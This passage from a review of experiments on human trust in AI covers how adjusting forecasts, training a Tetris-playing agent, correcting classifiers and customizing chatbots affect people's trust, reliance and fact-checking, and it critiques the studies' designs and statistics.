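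The researchers divided participants into six groups with three levels of control. Participants could change nothing, change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, or use the forecasts freely. At each level of control, one group also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. As in the earlier experiments, participants who could use the forecasts freely saw every forecast and did not have to choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

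Of those who did have to choose, 73.9% picked the model when they could adjust it and 51.1% when they could not. The graphs made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without them. Average errors, in bicycles per hour, followed a similar pattern:

| | With graphs | Without graphs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Change of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
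| Free use | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Both groups with some control did reliably better than the group with none. The advantage of free use over limited adjustment was not statistically significant. It may come from the design, since everyone with free use saw the model's forecasts, while people in the other groups who rejected the model did not. Seeing the forecasts did help some people. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 could see its forecasts.

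Errors were lower with the graphs at every level of control, but these differences could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably, so transparency may still help a little. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone studied them.

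## Teaching an AI to play Tetris or recognize images

Two research teams have studied how teaching a system, and not just adjusting its answers, affects people's trust in it, and got opposite results. Most people who trained a computer to play Tetris came to trust it more than they had trusted AI in general. People who corrected a face detector trusted it less than people who only marked its answers right or wrong.

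### Training a Tetris player

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time, and the player tries to fill whole rows with them, which makes those rows disappear. In *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*, Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024) had about 350 people train an AI to play the game. Participants first played for ten minutes themselves. They then had up to 20 minutes to watch the AI play and, after each move, press one key to encourage it or another to discourage it. They could speed up the game to see how well the AI was doing, and they submitted the AI when they were ready.

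Participants did all this twice, once with ordinary Tetris and once with a harder version in which they had to fill columns instead of rows. The analysis covers 355 people for the ordinary game and 349 for the column version.

The learning method comes from *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), which aimed to let people without technical training teach a machine. The method describes each move by how it changes certain features of the board, such as the height of the tallest column or the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. Each feature has a weight, and the weights predict how much the trainer will like a move:

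predicted reward = Σ *wᵢ* × Δ*fᵢ*

Here Δ*fᵢ* is the change in feature *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and Σ means adding up over all the features. When the trainer presses a key, the program compares the actual reward with its prediction and shifts each weight:

new *wᵢ* = old *wᵢ* + α × (actual reward − predicted reward) × Δ*fᵢ*

The number α sets the size of the shift. For the next piece, the program predicts the reward of every possible placement and chooses the placement with the highest prediction.

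Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two features, both weights start at 0, and α is 0.1. The AI makes a move that creates one hole and raises the tallest column by two cells, and the trainer presses "discourage", which counts as −1. The weight for holes falls to −0.1 and the weight for height to −0.2. The AI then chooses between two placements that each raise the tallest column by one cell, one of which also creates a hole. The predicted reward is −0.2 without the hole and −0.3 with it, so the AI avoids the hole.

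Dalangin and colleagues used a version with 47 weights, all starting at 0. Its features came from earlier research on Tetris, so the system contained a good deal of knowledge about the game before training began. The researchers call such a system "pre-cooked" and compare it to a meal kit, where anyone who roughly follows the instructions gets a similar dinner, though a careless cook can still ruin it.

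TAMER trains the AI on its trainer's approval, without using the game's score. Knox and Stone count a move as correct if and only if the trainer considers it correct. A trainer with poor ideas about how to play Tetris could therefore end up with an AI that plays badly in a way that looks right to them.

To measure how well each AI played, the researchers later had it place 1,000 random pieces and calculated its average points per piece. They measured trust on a five-point scale, asking "How trustworthy do you find AI?" at the start and "How trustworthy is your AI?" after the training. A person's gain in trust was the second rating minus the first.

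People who gained more trust were also more satisfied with how their AI played. The correlation was 0.50 for ordinary Tetris and 0.66 for the vertical version, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But gains in trust had no detectable relationship with the AI's score. The researchers also asked whether people would rather use their own AI or a pre-trained one, and compared the average gains in trust:

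| | Ordinary Tetris | Vertical Tetris |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their own AI | +1.24 | +0.70 |
| Preferred a pre-trained AI | +0.53 | −0.41 |

The two groups' AIs scored about equally well, so people who preferred their own AI didn't have a better one. Both groups had also given feedback about as often and as quickly. Dalangin and colleagues suggest that training an AI makes people feel that it is theirs, and that this psychological ownership raises their trust.

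### Problems with the Tetris result

The study's design supports a weaker conclusion than its results suggest. At face value, the results match what the IKEA effect would predict, with trust depending on whether people had made the AI and not on how well it worked.

Everyone in the study trained an AI. Dalangin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude that training caused the gains, because the study had no comparison group of people using an AI they hadn't trained. Watching any competent Tetris player for twenty minutes might have had the same effect.

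The two trust questions are also about different things. Someone asked about AI in general may think of deepfakes or self-driving cars, while "your AI" only places blocks. A person could give AI a 2 and their Tetris player a 4 without having changed their mind. The correlation between trust and satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because people rated both for the same AI in the same sitting. Someone who thinks it plays well will probably give it high marks on both.

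The study inferred ownership from whether people chose their own AI or a pre-trained one, rather than measuring it with a questionnaire. But people have other reasons for that choice. Those who trust their AI more will prefer to use it, in which case the table shows only that trust and preference are correlated.

Lastly, the missing correlation between trust and score may say little about the participants. If all the AIs played about equally well, there was hardly any difference in skill for trust to follow. For a straight-line relationship:

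correlation = *b* × (spread of scores / spread of trust gains)

where *b* is how much trust rises for each extra point of score, and the spreads are standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. The trust gains in the study had a spread of about 1.4. Suppose that each extra point per piece really did raise trust by half a point. If the AIs' scores had a spread of 2 points, the correlation would be about 0.71. If the spread was only 0.1 points, it would be about 0.04, and a sample of 350 can't reliably distinguish a correlation below about 0.10 from zero. The designers wanted a narrow spread, since the point of pre-cooking was to let people take part in training without much effect on the result.

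A comparison between the two games suggests that people responded to the AI's performance. The AI's features suited ordinary Tetris better than the vertical version. Trust gains were also lower in the vertical version, by 0.54 points among people who preferred their own AI and by 0.94 among those who preferred a pre-trained one. The vertical game was also harder and less familiar, so the AI's play may not be the only reason. But the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that trainers trust whatever they have trained.

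Chi and Malle (2024) ran the kind of comparison that the Tetris study lacked. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, they randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot or to supervise it while it learned how to behave in a healthcare setting. They controlled the robot's behaviour, which went from frequent mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. Teachers lost less trust than supervisors during the robot's early mistakes, and later trusted it more on additional tasks. They also gave themselves more of the credit for its progress, even when it learned slowly.

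This is better evidence that teaching can raise trust, but it doesn't show that the teachers trusted the robot too much. A robot that rarely makes mistakes deserves a lot of trust, and the supervisors may have trusted it too little.

Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, found no such effect in a controlled study at Bielefeld University. People who were more involved in teaching a robot felt they had invested more of themselves in it, but they didn't feel more strongly that it was theirs or trust it more than less involved people did. This counts against the ownership explanation in particular, since the greater investment should have produced a stronger feeling of ownership and didn't.

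### Correcting a face detector

The second line of research started from a similar expectation. In studies of human teams, people trusted decisions more when they had a say in them, and less when others ignored what they said. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) predicted that people would likewise trust a system more if it improved after their feedback, and less if it did not.

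Researchers showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and planted errors, missing some faces and boxing some areas that contained no face. Half the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds after each round while it supposedly updated. The other half only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

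Within each half, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw the system make 18 errors on 90 photographs. After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy, and at the end they rated their trust in it using three statements, such as "The system performs reliably."

People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. Generalized eta squared, roughly the share of variation in people's answers associated with which group they were in, was 0.035 for perceived accuracy and 0.049 for trust. The difference in trust works out to about 0.45 standard deviations, similar in size to the IKEA effect but in the opposite direction.

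The prediction about improvement failed. Correcting the system lowered trust and perceived accuracy whether it got better, stayed the same or got worse. Participants noticed these changes, and their ratings of how the system had changed depended strongly on what it had actually done, with an effect size of 0.405. Compared with people who saw constant accuracy, those who saw it improve were also more convinced that it had used their corrections. Many of them thought they had helped improve it, but the improvement didn't make up for the effect of correcting errors.

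This counts against the idea that people overtrust systems they have taught. These participants put in more work than the others and had more control over the system, or believed they did, yet they thought less of it.

### Correcting a text classifier

The 2020 experiment changed two things at once, because only the people who corrected boxes believed that the system was learning from them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three new experiments by the same team, the first of which separated correcting boxes from believing that the system was learning. It used the same photographs with a constant accuracy of 80%. Some people corrected boxes and others only marked answers right or wrong, and some people in each group were told that the system would learn from their responses.

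The other two experiments replaced photographs with short passages from textbooks. A simple but real classifier labelled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its decision. The researchers gave it noticeable flaws, such as counting the word "hardware" as a sign of history. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier labelled 80% correctly in every round.

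One group believed they were checking quality for the researchers, not giving feedback. Another corrected the labels and rated how relevant the highlighted words were. A third group did the same and also changed the list of words to the five they considered most important. People in both feedback groups believed the classifier was learning from them, although it never changed. The third experiment repeated the second with students and varied the order of the rounds in case the original order had affected the results.

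The table gives the main results. Where there is a reliable effect, the number is its generalized eta squared.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Faces in photographs | Subject of a text | Subject of a text, order varied |
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
| Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
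| Effect of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
| Perceived accuracy over the three rounds | Fell (0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if feedback had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

In the paper's first experiment, correcting errors with an objective answer had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy just missed significance, although the abstract states that it lowered both. The one reliable difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had worsened more over the session (0.037). The researchers reused data from the 2020 experiment for two of the four groups, so the new experiment is not an independent replication. The evidence that correction lowers trust therefore still comes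 mainly from 2020.

In the first experiment, whether people believed the system was learning from them did not affect any measure. If that result is right, the drop in 2020 came from the work of correcting the system, not from disappointment that it failed to learn.

The changes over time are clearer. In the first experiment, people in all groups thought the face detector was getting worse. In the other two, people in all groups thought the text classifier was getting better, even those who had no reason to think it was learning. None of the systems changed. The order of the passages probably caused some of the rise in the second experiment. The rise was much smaller when the order varied, although the participants were also different.

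This second finding may matter more for calibration than the first, because the trust gap rose with people's estimates whether or not they had taught the system anything.

### Why correcting and shaping might differ

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by the kind of feedback users give. Feedback is objective when there is one right answer, such as whether a face is in a photograph, and subjective when it depends on the user's judgment, such as which five words in a passage are most important. Users giving objective feedback are correcting a faulty system's mistakes, while those giving subjective feedback are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking, which may feel more like control than repair.

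Correcting an AI on a task with objective answers might lower trust partly because it draws attention to the AI's errors. In the photograph task, people could confirm a correct answer in a moment but had to delete or draw boxes to fix an error. People who made corrections therefore spent more of their time on the system's failures and may have remembered them better. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) also considered the possibility that people found the extra work a nuisance and rated the system lower because of it.

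Research on recommendation software fits the other half of the explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study in which users of a tool for finding academic papers could change how much weight it gave to different sources of recommendations. These users judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. But relevance is partly up to the user, so it is unclear whether they were mistaken.

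The Tetris study also fits this account fairly well. The final score was objective, but participants pressed keys to give their opinions of the AI's moves, and TAMER used those opinions to shape how it played. Each participant was therefore training the AI to play the way they liked, which makes it easy to be satisfied with the result.

The text experiments detected no drop in trust from subjective feedback, but they didn't find a rise either, and they were too small to rule out a drop. If editing the words had lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, as correcting boxes did in 2020, a comparison between two of the three groups would have missed it about four times in ten in the second experiment and more than half the time in the third. The first experiment also found no significant drop, even though its feedback was objective. To establish that the kind of feedback matters, researchers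 would have to vary it within a single experiment, which Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

The tasks also differed in that people could edit words whether the label was right or wrong, while work on the boxes was concentrated on errors. That difference alone could explain why no drop appeared, even if it doesn't matter whether feedback is a matter of opinion.

Only the text classifier showed reasons for its answers, and reasons can change what people believe about a system. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* tested this effect by having people watch a classifier learn from feedback.

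In this 2018 experiment, people first saw a session without explanations, and only 35% of them believed the classifier had learned the right rule. Later sessions added explanations to the same examples, predictions and corrections, and people's trust changed depending on what the explanations showed. The highlighted words in the text task may therefore have affected trust in all three groups, which could have hidden an effect of correction.

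The strongest evidence against a simple rule comes from another text task, in *No Explainability without Accountability* by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues. In two experiments with 180 people each, participants imagined sorting their boss's emails into hockey and baseball with a classifier's help. Some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the labels, and some named the three words they thought should matter most. Half of each group also saw which words the classifier had relied on.

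Two results are the opposite of what we would expect if giving objective feedback lowered trust and giving subjective feedback raised it. With a classifier that was right about 75% of the time, giving feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, even though whether an email is about hockey is an objective question. With one that was right about 95% of the time, asking people to name important words without showing them an explanation lowered trust, even though choosing those words is a matter of judgment.

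Timing may explain part of the conflict. Smith-Renner and colleagues told people that the classifier would use their feedback only after they had reviewed all the emails, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's mail. People who had given detailed feedback expected more improvement, so they may have been rating the classifier they hoped to get. The people who corrected faces had already used the system for three rounds and were rating what they had seen. Teaching might raise trust before people see the results and lower it after they have spent a while fixing errors, but no experiment here followed the same people through both stages.

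None of these studies measured reliance on advice. The Tetris AI gave no advice, and the people who checked photographs and passages had to judge every answer themselves. They were good at it, because the researchers excluded anyone who recognized fewer than 75% of the system's errors or of its correct answers. Chatbot users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so they can't correct it.

That could reverse the effect of correction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and that its user remembers each error she corrects as 1.25 errors. If she notices all 20, she will count 25 errors and put its accuracy at 75%, which is 5 points too low. If she notices only half of them, she will count 12.5 errors and put its accuracy at 87.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. The traveller who corrects her assistant's recipes but never checks its passport rules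 is like the second user, because she notices only some of its errors.

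## Giving a chatbot a name, a look and a character

Unlike teaching a chatbot, giving it a name or a face shouldn't make it more accurate. Experiments on this kind of customization go back to 2007, and most measured how people felt about the agent, not whether they relied on it when it was wrong.

### An agent that people thought they had chosen

In *Role of Choice and Customization on Users' Interaction with Embodied Conversational Agents*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2007) had people discuss what to pack for a trip abroad and which study-abroad program to choose with a talking head on a screen. An experimenter, not an AI, controlled the head remotely while watching and listening to each participant, according to Georgia Tech's description of the project.

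Some participants stated their preferences and believed that the system would use them to find the agent that suited them best, while others were just given an agent. The customization was an illusion, but participants who believed in it found their agent more likeable, trustworthy and useful than the others did.

The researchers also varied whether the agent introduced itself as a travel consultant with more than ten years' experience or as a receptionist who had started at a travel agency the week before. This made little or no difference to people's impressions. Participants may have ignored the credentials because they reasoned that a talking head has no work experience. If they believed the credentials, their impressions would look poorly calibrated, since an experienced consultant should give better advice.

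Xiao and colleagues also measured influence, which most later studies did not. They compared each participant's ranking of items to pack, such as an umbrella and a power converter, with the agent's ranking, and found that agents were more persuasive when participants thought they had chosen them. The illusion of choice therefore changed what people did as well as what they felt. But the items have no correct ranking, so the result doesn't show that people followed bad advice.

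### A chatbot with blue eyes

Wald, Heyselaar and Bosse (2021), in *Make your own*, set out to replicate this result with real customization. They preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Of the 171 participants, 81 customized a chatbot and 90 were given a generic one. Those who customized theirs chose its name, sex, skin tone, eye color, hair color, nationality and interests. They never saw the appearance they had chosen, because the chatbot was text-only.

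Each participant chatted for ten minutes about personal interests with Mitsuku, a publicly available chatbot. Mitsuku could not be customized, so in the customization group a hidden researcher edited its messages, following prepared scripts, to match the choices the participant had made.

People who customized the chatbot rated their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.32 for those who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.163), so Wald and colleagues rejected their main hypothesis. Customization made the chatbot seem more human, by 0.42 standard deviations (p = 0.008), but had no reliable effect on how well people thought it handled a conversation.

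One theory is that people tend to treat computers as social beings, and so may give a human-like machine some of the trust they would give a person. Customization could then raise trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. Wald and colleagues argue that choosing the traits was what mattered, because the generic chatbot displayed the same kinds of human cues. However, a person had edited the messages in only one of the groups, which might have made those messages sound more human.

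### Why the indirect effect is weak evidence

To test the route through human-likeness, Wald and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into parts:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much customization raises perceived human-likeness, about 0.40 units, and *b* is how much more people trust a chatbot they rate one unit more human-like, with customization held constant. The researchers estimated the indirect effect, *a* × *b*, at 0.344 points of trust (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.58), which implies that *b* was roughly 0.86.

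This interval excludes zero, so the indirect effect is statistically significant even though the total effect is not. But the experiment randomized only who customized a chatbot, not how human-like people found it, so *b* is a correlation between two ratings from the same questionnaire.

Suppose customizing makes a chatbot seem more human but doesn't change anyone's trust, and cheerful participants rate everything highly. Then *a* is positive because of the customizing, and *b* is positive because the cheerful participants give high ratings for both humanness and trust. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect on trust that doesn't exist. The total effect is safer evidence because it compares trust between two randomly assigned groups.

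Wald and colleagues, like some statisticians, accept indirect effects even when the total effect isn't significant. One reason to do so is that the total effect can be harder to detect, and their sample was smaller than planned. They had calculated that they needed 249 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one an earlier study had found. With 171 people, the chance was still about 85%.

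The observed difference in trust was roughly 0.23 standard deviations, about half the size the study was designed to detect. If that is the true size, a study of 171 people would detect it about one time in three, and even one of 249 people would detect it less than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about −0.1 to 0.8 points, so the results are compatible with customization having no effect on trust or a fairly large one.

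Feeling closer to a chatbot may be a more dependable result. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes after generating a picture for it, picking a ready-made one or having none. Generating a picture increased rapport, and the type of picture accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the chatbots also imitated the user's writing style without telling them. People found these chatbots less satisfying and, oddly, less adaptive than ones whose style stayed the same. Users seem to have valued generating a picture themselves more than having the system adapt its writing style to theirs.

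### Shopping agents

Two larger experiments tested whether customization makes an AI's recommendations more credible. In the first, *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (Yang, 2026), people in an imaginary online shop received a recommendation from a human agent, an ordinary AI agent or an AI agent they had named. They then rated the agent on six qualities, including how reliable, knowledgeable and skilled it seemed.

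On a seven-point scale, the ordinary AI scored 0.94 points below the human, and the named AI scored 0.69 below. In a direct comparison, the named AI scored 0.26 points higher than the ordinary one (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.50). People who found an agent more credible were also more willing to use it, accept its recommendation and buy the product.

Yang's exclusions make the benefit of naming doubtful. Of the 806 people recruited, Yang removed 5 who looked like bots and then 91 who had rushed the naming task or given an invalid name, such as a single letter, which left 710. Only one of the three groups had named anything, so all 91 must have come from that group. If the groups started out equal in size, it lost about a third of its members.

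The careless people in the other groups stayed in because they had no naming task to fail, and this alone could create a difference. Suppose a third of every group is careless and rates any agent 4.2, everyone else rates it 5.0, and naming has no effect. The ordinary AI then averages 4.73, while the named AI averages 5.0 because its careless raters were removed. That difference of 0.27 is about the size of the real result. These ratings are invented, and careless people may not give lower ones. Yang could have avoided the problem by comparing everyone assigned to each group.

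In the second experiment, people in the customization group described how their agent should look, gave it a personality and a way of speaking, and named it. Yang told them that these descriptions would be used to create it. The exclusions were lighter this time, leaving 766 of 802 people, though again the careless customizers went and their counterparts stayed. Yang reports that customized agents were more credible than standard ones, and also measured psychological ownership by asking people how far they felt that the AI agent was theirs. The advantage of the customized agent depended on the answer:

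| Feeling of ownership | Credibility of customized agent minus standard agent |
|---|---|
| Low | +0.67 |
| Moderate | +0.43 |
| High | −0.48 (not significant) |

Customization had no benefit for the people who felt most strongly that the agent was theirs, though they might be expected to benefit most if it worked by creating a sense of ownership. Yang suggests that people who already feel this way judge the agent favorably whether or not they have customized it.

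The table is also hard to interpret because customizing an agent made people feel more ownership of it, so the two groups in each row are no longer alike. Someone who feels strong ownership of a standard agent they did nothing to shape is probably unusual, and may simply be enthusiastic about AI. Differences between such people and customizers who feel the same ownership may therefore be partly due to the kinds of people in each group.

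Yang also concludes that people who feel strong ownership of an AI can find it more credible than a human agent. The analysis in the table can't show this because it doesn't include the human agent. Yang didn't ask people whether they felt that a human agent belonged to them, reasonably thinking the question would be strange.

Both experiments used a scenario and a single session. Yang measured acceptance by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I would follow the agent's recommendation". Participants spent no money, and the experiments included no bad recommendations for them to catch. The results therefore show whether people expect to follow an agent, not whether they follow it when it is wrong.

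### From trusting advice to taking it

A working chatbot gives a better test of whether trust leads to action. In *SmartEats*, Liang, Wang and Luo (2025) built a diet adviser on OpenAI's GPT-4 and randomly assigned 214 people to use it with or without customization. Customizers could make it extroverted or introverted and formal or casual, and could add up to 30 words of their own, such as a request for a fitness expert or a Yorkshire accent. The others got a random personality and style. After the conversation, the adviser recommended dishes, and a week later the researchers asked people what they had eaten.

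| | Customized | Not customized |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser (0–6) | 4.50 | 4.19 |
| Perceived accuracy of the recommendations (0–6) | 4.96 | 4.79 |
| Accepted a recommended dish | 98% | 97% |
| Tried the dish or something similar, among those who remembered it a week later | 56% | 55% |

People who customized the adviser trusted it more, and this was the only statistically significant difference. They did not reliably think its recommendations were more accurate, and they were no more likely to act on them. They did rate its general dietary suggestions higher, at 4.94 compared with 4.64.

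These results fit the idea that people can come to like an assistant without coming to believe or obey it, but they are not strong evidence that customization leaves behaviour unchanged. Almost everyone accepted a dish, so customizers had little room to accept more. Only 140 people answered the later survey, and 72 of them remembered a dish well enough for the researchers to count whether they had tried it. Accuracy is also loosely defined here, because a recommendation can suit someone's tastes without being nutritious.

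The largest study, *Customizability in Conversational Agents and Their Impact on Health Engagement (Stage 2)* by Paul, Bartmann and Clark (2024), found even less. Its 2,437 participants talked to an agent that recommended a cognitive training exercise. Depending on their group, they could choose the agent's name, gender and picture, choose one of four personalities, do both or do neither. Being able to customize the agent made it seem more similar to the user, but did not change people's experience of it or whether they complied with its recommendation.

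This was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data, so the result did not affect whether the study would be published. The study had enough participants that it would almost certainly have detected a difference in ratings as large as the 0.23 standard deviations that Wald and colleagues observed for trust. Paul and colleagues also found that people who saw their agent as more customizable found it more likeable and useful. But this is a correlation, and liking an agent may lead people to rate it as more customizable.

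### Why people customize

In these experiments, the researchers decided who would customize an agent and what could be changed. People who do it by choice often want something other than a friendlier companion. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customized a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini in a lasting way, for example through standing instructions. Most gave more than one reason:

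| Reason for customizing | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More useful practical help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| More trustworthy and reliable answers | 24% |
| More disagreement and honest criticism | 19% |
| A more human or less human manner | 14% |
| Creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of themselves | 10% |

About a quarter of these users customized the AI partly so that they could trust it. They asked it to cite credible sources or to admit when it did not know something, and some hoped this would spare them constant checking. Checking less is sensible if the instructions work, but if they only make the answers look more careful, users give up a safeguard without getting more reliable answers. Skjuve and colleagues suspect that customization may inflate trust in this way, but they did not measure whether the customized systems were more accurate.

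Other users wanted an AI that would argue with them. One complained that recent models agreed with everything and that this tendency was "quite resistant to my instructions". After trying customization, this user had a low opinion of the assistant's judgment, which is the opposite of overtrust.

Of the 14% who adjusted how human the AI seemed, some made it seem more human and others less. One preferred it colder, to feel "a bit more in control". If customization builds trust by making an assistant seem human, users like this one should trust theirs less after customizing it. The experiments by Wald and colleagues and by Yang could not easily test this, because they invited people to give an agent personal traits.

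People also want different characters for different tasks. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 and eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants set the sliders at the start, then could move one after each exchange as they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project. When discussing the deadline, 63% experimented gradually, often turning qualities up. When discussing the nightmare, 63% moved the sliders back and forth in response to the chatbot's replies. When discussing the team project, the largest group (48%) mostly left the sliders alone.

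The researchers report that trust rose from 3.57 to 3.85 on a five-point scale. As in the Tetris study, the first figure measures people's trust in AI generally and the second measures their trust in the system they had just used. The study also had no group without sliders, so people might have given GPT-4.1 the higher score simply because it answered them well.

### Credible, but how accurate?

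Yang's first experiment compared only how credible the agents seemed, so it doesn't show whether naming the AI made people's opinion of it more or less accurate. That depends on how good the recommendations were.

The adviser in the diet study did make errors. One customizer complained that it had recommended turkey after learning that its user was a vegetarian. That mistake was easy to spot, but a wrong claim about nutrition might not have been. Liang and colleagues did not test whether customizers were slower to notice such claims or quicker to excuse them. Skjuve and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues that gives some reason to expect customizers to be quicker to excuse errors. In it, people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its failures more readily. But forgiving an assistant is different from believing it, since a user can excuse the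 turkey recommendation and still check the next recipe more carefully.

In a survey by Skjuve and colleagues, one user credited a customized AI with "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". Calculating a trust gap would require comparing that estimate with the AI's actual accuracy, but nobody had tested that user's AI on questions with known answers.

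## Customized chatbots and the checking of facts

Customizing a chatbot could make people believe its answers more, check them less, or both. One can happen without the other, because people sometimes check answers they believe and don't check answers they doubt. An experiment with Google's Gemini measured people's belief in its answers and their stated intention to check them, but not whether they actually did.

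### Shorter answers about health

Lee, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter and Simpler*, had 194 people ask Gemini four prepared health questions, chosen to be controversial so that participants might suspect misinformation. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first used Gemini as is, the second could explore its options for changing an answer, and the third had to use those options. Requiring the third group to customize avoids the problem that people who choose to customize may differ from those who don't.

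According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, users can make an answer shorter or longer, simplify its language, change its tone, and switch between versions. These options change one answer at a time, so using them is more like adjusting a forecast than naming a chatbot. They give people little reason to think that Gemini knows more about health, and a shorter answer might omit an important caveat.

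The researchers expected customization to make people feel more in control, and so more satisfied. They also expected control to make Gemini seem more credible, and credibility to make people less inclined to check its facts. Another prediction was that customizing would encourage mental shortcuts, which would also raise credibility and reduce checking. *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, the team's summary of the experiment, supports only part of this chain:

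| Link | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Customizing → sense of control | Rise | Rise |
| Sense of control → satisfaction | Rise | Rise |
| Sense of control → credibility of Gemini | Rise | Rise |
| Credibility → intention to check facts | Fall | No effect |
| Sense of control → intention to check facts | No prediction | Rise |

Customizing could therefore affect checking through control in two ways:

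indirect effect on intention to check = *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* × *d*

Here *a* is how much customizing raises the sense of control, *b* is how much control raises the intention to check, *c* is how much control raises credibility, and *d* is how much credibility changes the intention to check. The researchers expected *d* to be negative. Customizing would reduce checking overall by these routes only if *d* were below −*b*/*c*. If *b* were 0.2 and *c* were 0.4, for example, each extra point of credibility would have to lower the intention to check by more than half a point. In the experiment, credibility had no detectable effect on the intention to check.

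As in the experiment on choosing a chatbot's looks, only link *a* rests on random assignment, and the other links are correlations within one questionnaire. Customizers may also have read two versions of each answer, which would have given them more time to become suspicious and a chance to notice differences between the versions.

### Believing an answer and checking it anyway

Someone can find Gemini more credible and still have more reason to check it. A person who weighs the costs will check an answer if:

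chance it is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

In an invented example, a user thinks there is a 20% chance that an answer is wrong, that acting on a wrong answer would cost her $50, and that checking would take $12 worth of effort. The expected loss is $10, so she doesn't check. After customizing the chatbot, she puts the chance of an error at 15%, which lowers the expected loss to $7.50. But if feeling in control also makes checking seem to take only $5 worth of effort, she checks. The experiment did not test whether control makes checking feel easier. Feeling in control could instead make people feel more responsible for the answer.

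In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 25% of participants said that whether they checked a chatbot's answers depended on how serious a mistake might be, while 11% said they did not check at all. One participant said they were more likely to check when an error would matter more, the subject was less familiar or the answer seemed less logical.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trusted its answers. The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). It became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04) when Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, so trusting users may check slightly less.

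Pyae also asked survey respondents whether they often had a chatbot rephrase, shorten or improve its answers, which is close to what the Gemini customizers did. People who did this more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.48) and felt somewhat more in control (0.22). But feeling in control had almost no relationship with double-checking (0.06). If control encourages checking, as the Gemini results suggest, we might expect a stronger relationship. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Pyae asked about general habits and Lee and colleagues asked about particular health answers.

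Both studies relied on what people said about themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) instead used a browser extension to record which websites 199 people visited while answering six factual questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answers. Some checked regardless of the question, while others accepted the chatbot's answers by default.

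If checking is largely a habit, changing the length of a few answers may not affect it much, whatever people say they intend. The experiment also paid only £0.10 a question, so people had little to lose by not checking. Checking with another AI predicted more accurate answers, but searching the web did not.

### A campus chatbot and ChatGPT

A chatbot can also seem more accurate because of changes that someone else made to it. At the end of 2024, a German university introduced its own chatbot, which ran by default on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. For *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and staff, 116 of whom used both chatbots at least once a month.

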